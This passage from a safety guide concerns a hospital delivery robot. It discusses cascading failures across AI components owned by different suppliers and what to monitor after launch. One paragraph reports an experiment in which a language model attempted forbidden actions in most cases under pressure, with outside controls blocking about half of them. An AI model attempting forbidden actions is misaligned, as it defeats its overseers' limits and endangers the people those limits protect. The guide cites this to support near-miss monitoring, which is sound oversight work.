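The hospital may not be able to switch every safeguard on and off, because it does not own them all. One company may supply the robot, another the filter and a third the remote operators. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the build-up of effects across such a chain a "cascade" and want auditors to study it as well as the individual parts and the finished product.

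Their main example is a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside AI service reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis, so the system adds a crisis plan. A language model, released by its developer for others to use, then writes a therapeutic reply. As a result, the system treats a passing complaint about stress as a high-priority case with a formal report.

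Each step could pass its own test. The database found relevant messages, the AI service may be right to treat late nights as a warning sign, and the language model followed the plan it received. Auditors who tested only the language model would miss the problem. If they tested the finished chatbot, they might find the unnecessary report but not which step caused it.

Neumann and Singh look at cascades in two ways. A component cascade concerns how each part changes what other parts receive. A stakeholder cascade concerns who controls each part and what they can see. The database's owner may not know that another company uses the messages to detect crises, and that company may not know that its answer leads to a formal report. With AI agents, the chain can also change from one request to the next, because an agent may choose its tools as it works.

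The paper is conceptual. It reports no audit of a real chatbot, and its crisis example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cascades are. Other research has measured parts of the problem, including Alotaibi and Ahmed's work on a stack of safeguards and some earlier work on chains of small AI models, which found that performance declined. No one has tested whether a cascade audit across several companies finds more problems than ordinary testing, or how much it would cost.

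An auditor could easily try a basic version by sending the chatbot the same message with and without the employee's history, then with and without the crisis service, and recording what each part receives and sends. If the report disappears without the history, the auditor knows that the history helped trigger it. The companies would have to agree to this testing in their contracts. Neumann and Singh also warn that revealing the details of safety components can help attackers, so the auditor may need access that the public does not have.

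The contracts for the delivery robot should require each supplier to announce changes in advance, record versions and support joint tests. Otherwise a filter update could suddenly invalidate the hospital's test results.

### What to monitor in use

Testing cannot cover everything that happens on a ward, so the hospital should keep counting after the launch, bearing in mind that a fall in the count can be as worrying as a rise.

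| What to count | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Operator overrides | The robot stops too easily | Operators have given up on the override |
| Protective stops | Corridors are busier, or a sensor is dirty | Someone has disabled a sensor |
| Complaints | The robot is annoying or frightening people | People no longer expect an answer |
| Workarounds | A safeguard is blocking necessary work | Staff are hiding them |
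| Near misses | Protections are weakening, or staff are reporting more | Staff are reporting less |

The hospital should divide most of these counts by the number of deliveries, since a busier robot will naturally stop more often.

Near misses matter because a working safeguard can hide a growing problem. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden action in 82% of cases under one kind of pressure. The action took effect in 41% of cases, because outside controls blocked the other attempts. Counting only the harmful results would have missed half of the attempts. The robot's log should likewise record each time the protective stop prevented a collision, and what the robot was trying to do.

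The hospital should talk to staff about their workarounds as well as count them. Habli and colleagues describe how intensive care nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency sometimes act on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. If the delivery robot refused to release a drug without an electronic prescription, nurses might keep a private supply in a cupboard. The hospital should find out why they need the supply before removing it.

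Monitoring can also have side effects. Detailed logs may identify patients, and nurses who think managers are using the logs to judge them may stop reporting near misses. The hospital can store most events without images and keep the reports separate from staff appraisals.

One named person should collect the reports and send each to the owners of all the safeguards involved. For example, a report about a stuck robot should reach the privacy officer as well as the robot engineer, because the filter may have prevented the operator from helping. The maker and other suppliers need to know about problems with their parts. The outside reviewer should receive every serious report directly and have the power to suspend the robot, and regulators should receive the reports that the law requires. Staff and patient representatives should see a regular summary, and anyone who reports a problem should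 hear what happened next.

The hospital should decide in advance which numbers will trigger a new analysis, because people can explain away almost any figure once they have seen it. Suppose operators normally use the override 12 times a month. Reasonable triggers would be a month with 20 or more overrides, or one with 5 or fewer. If overrides occur independently and nothing has changed, each of these will happen by chance only about once in four years.

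Some events should trigger an analysis whatever the counts show:

- The robot injures someone, or a near miss involves more than one safeguard.
- Someone finds that an assumption in the safeguard table is false.
- A supplier changes its software, or the hospital changes a safeguard.
- The robot moves to a new ward, or the hospital cuts the staff who supervise it.
- A relevant law or standard changes.

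The analysis can start with the part of the map that the event affects, and may take only an hour for a minor change. If someone has been hurt, the hospital should keep the robot off the ward until the team has finished the analysis and tested any new combination of safeguards.
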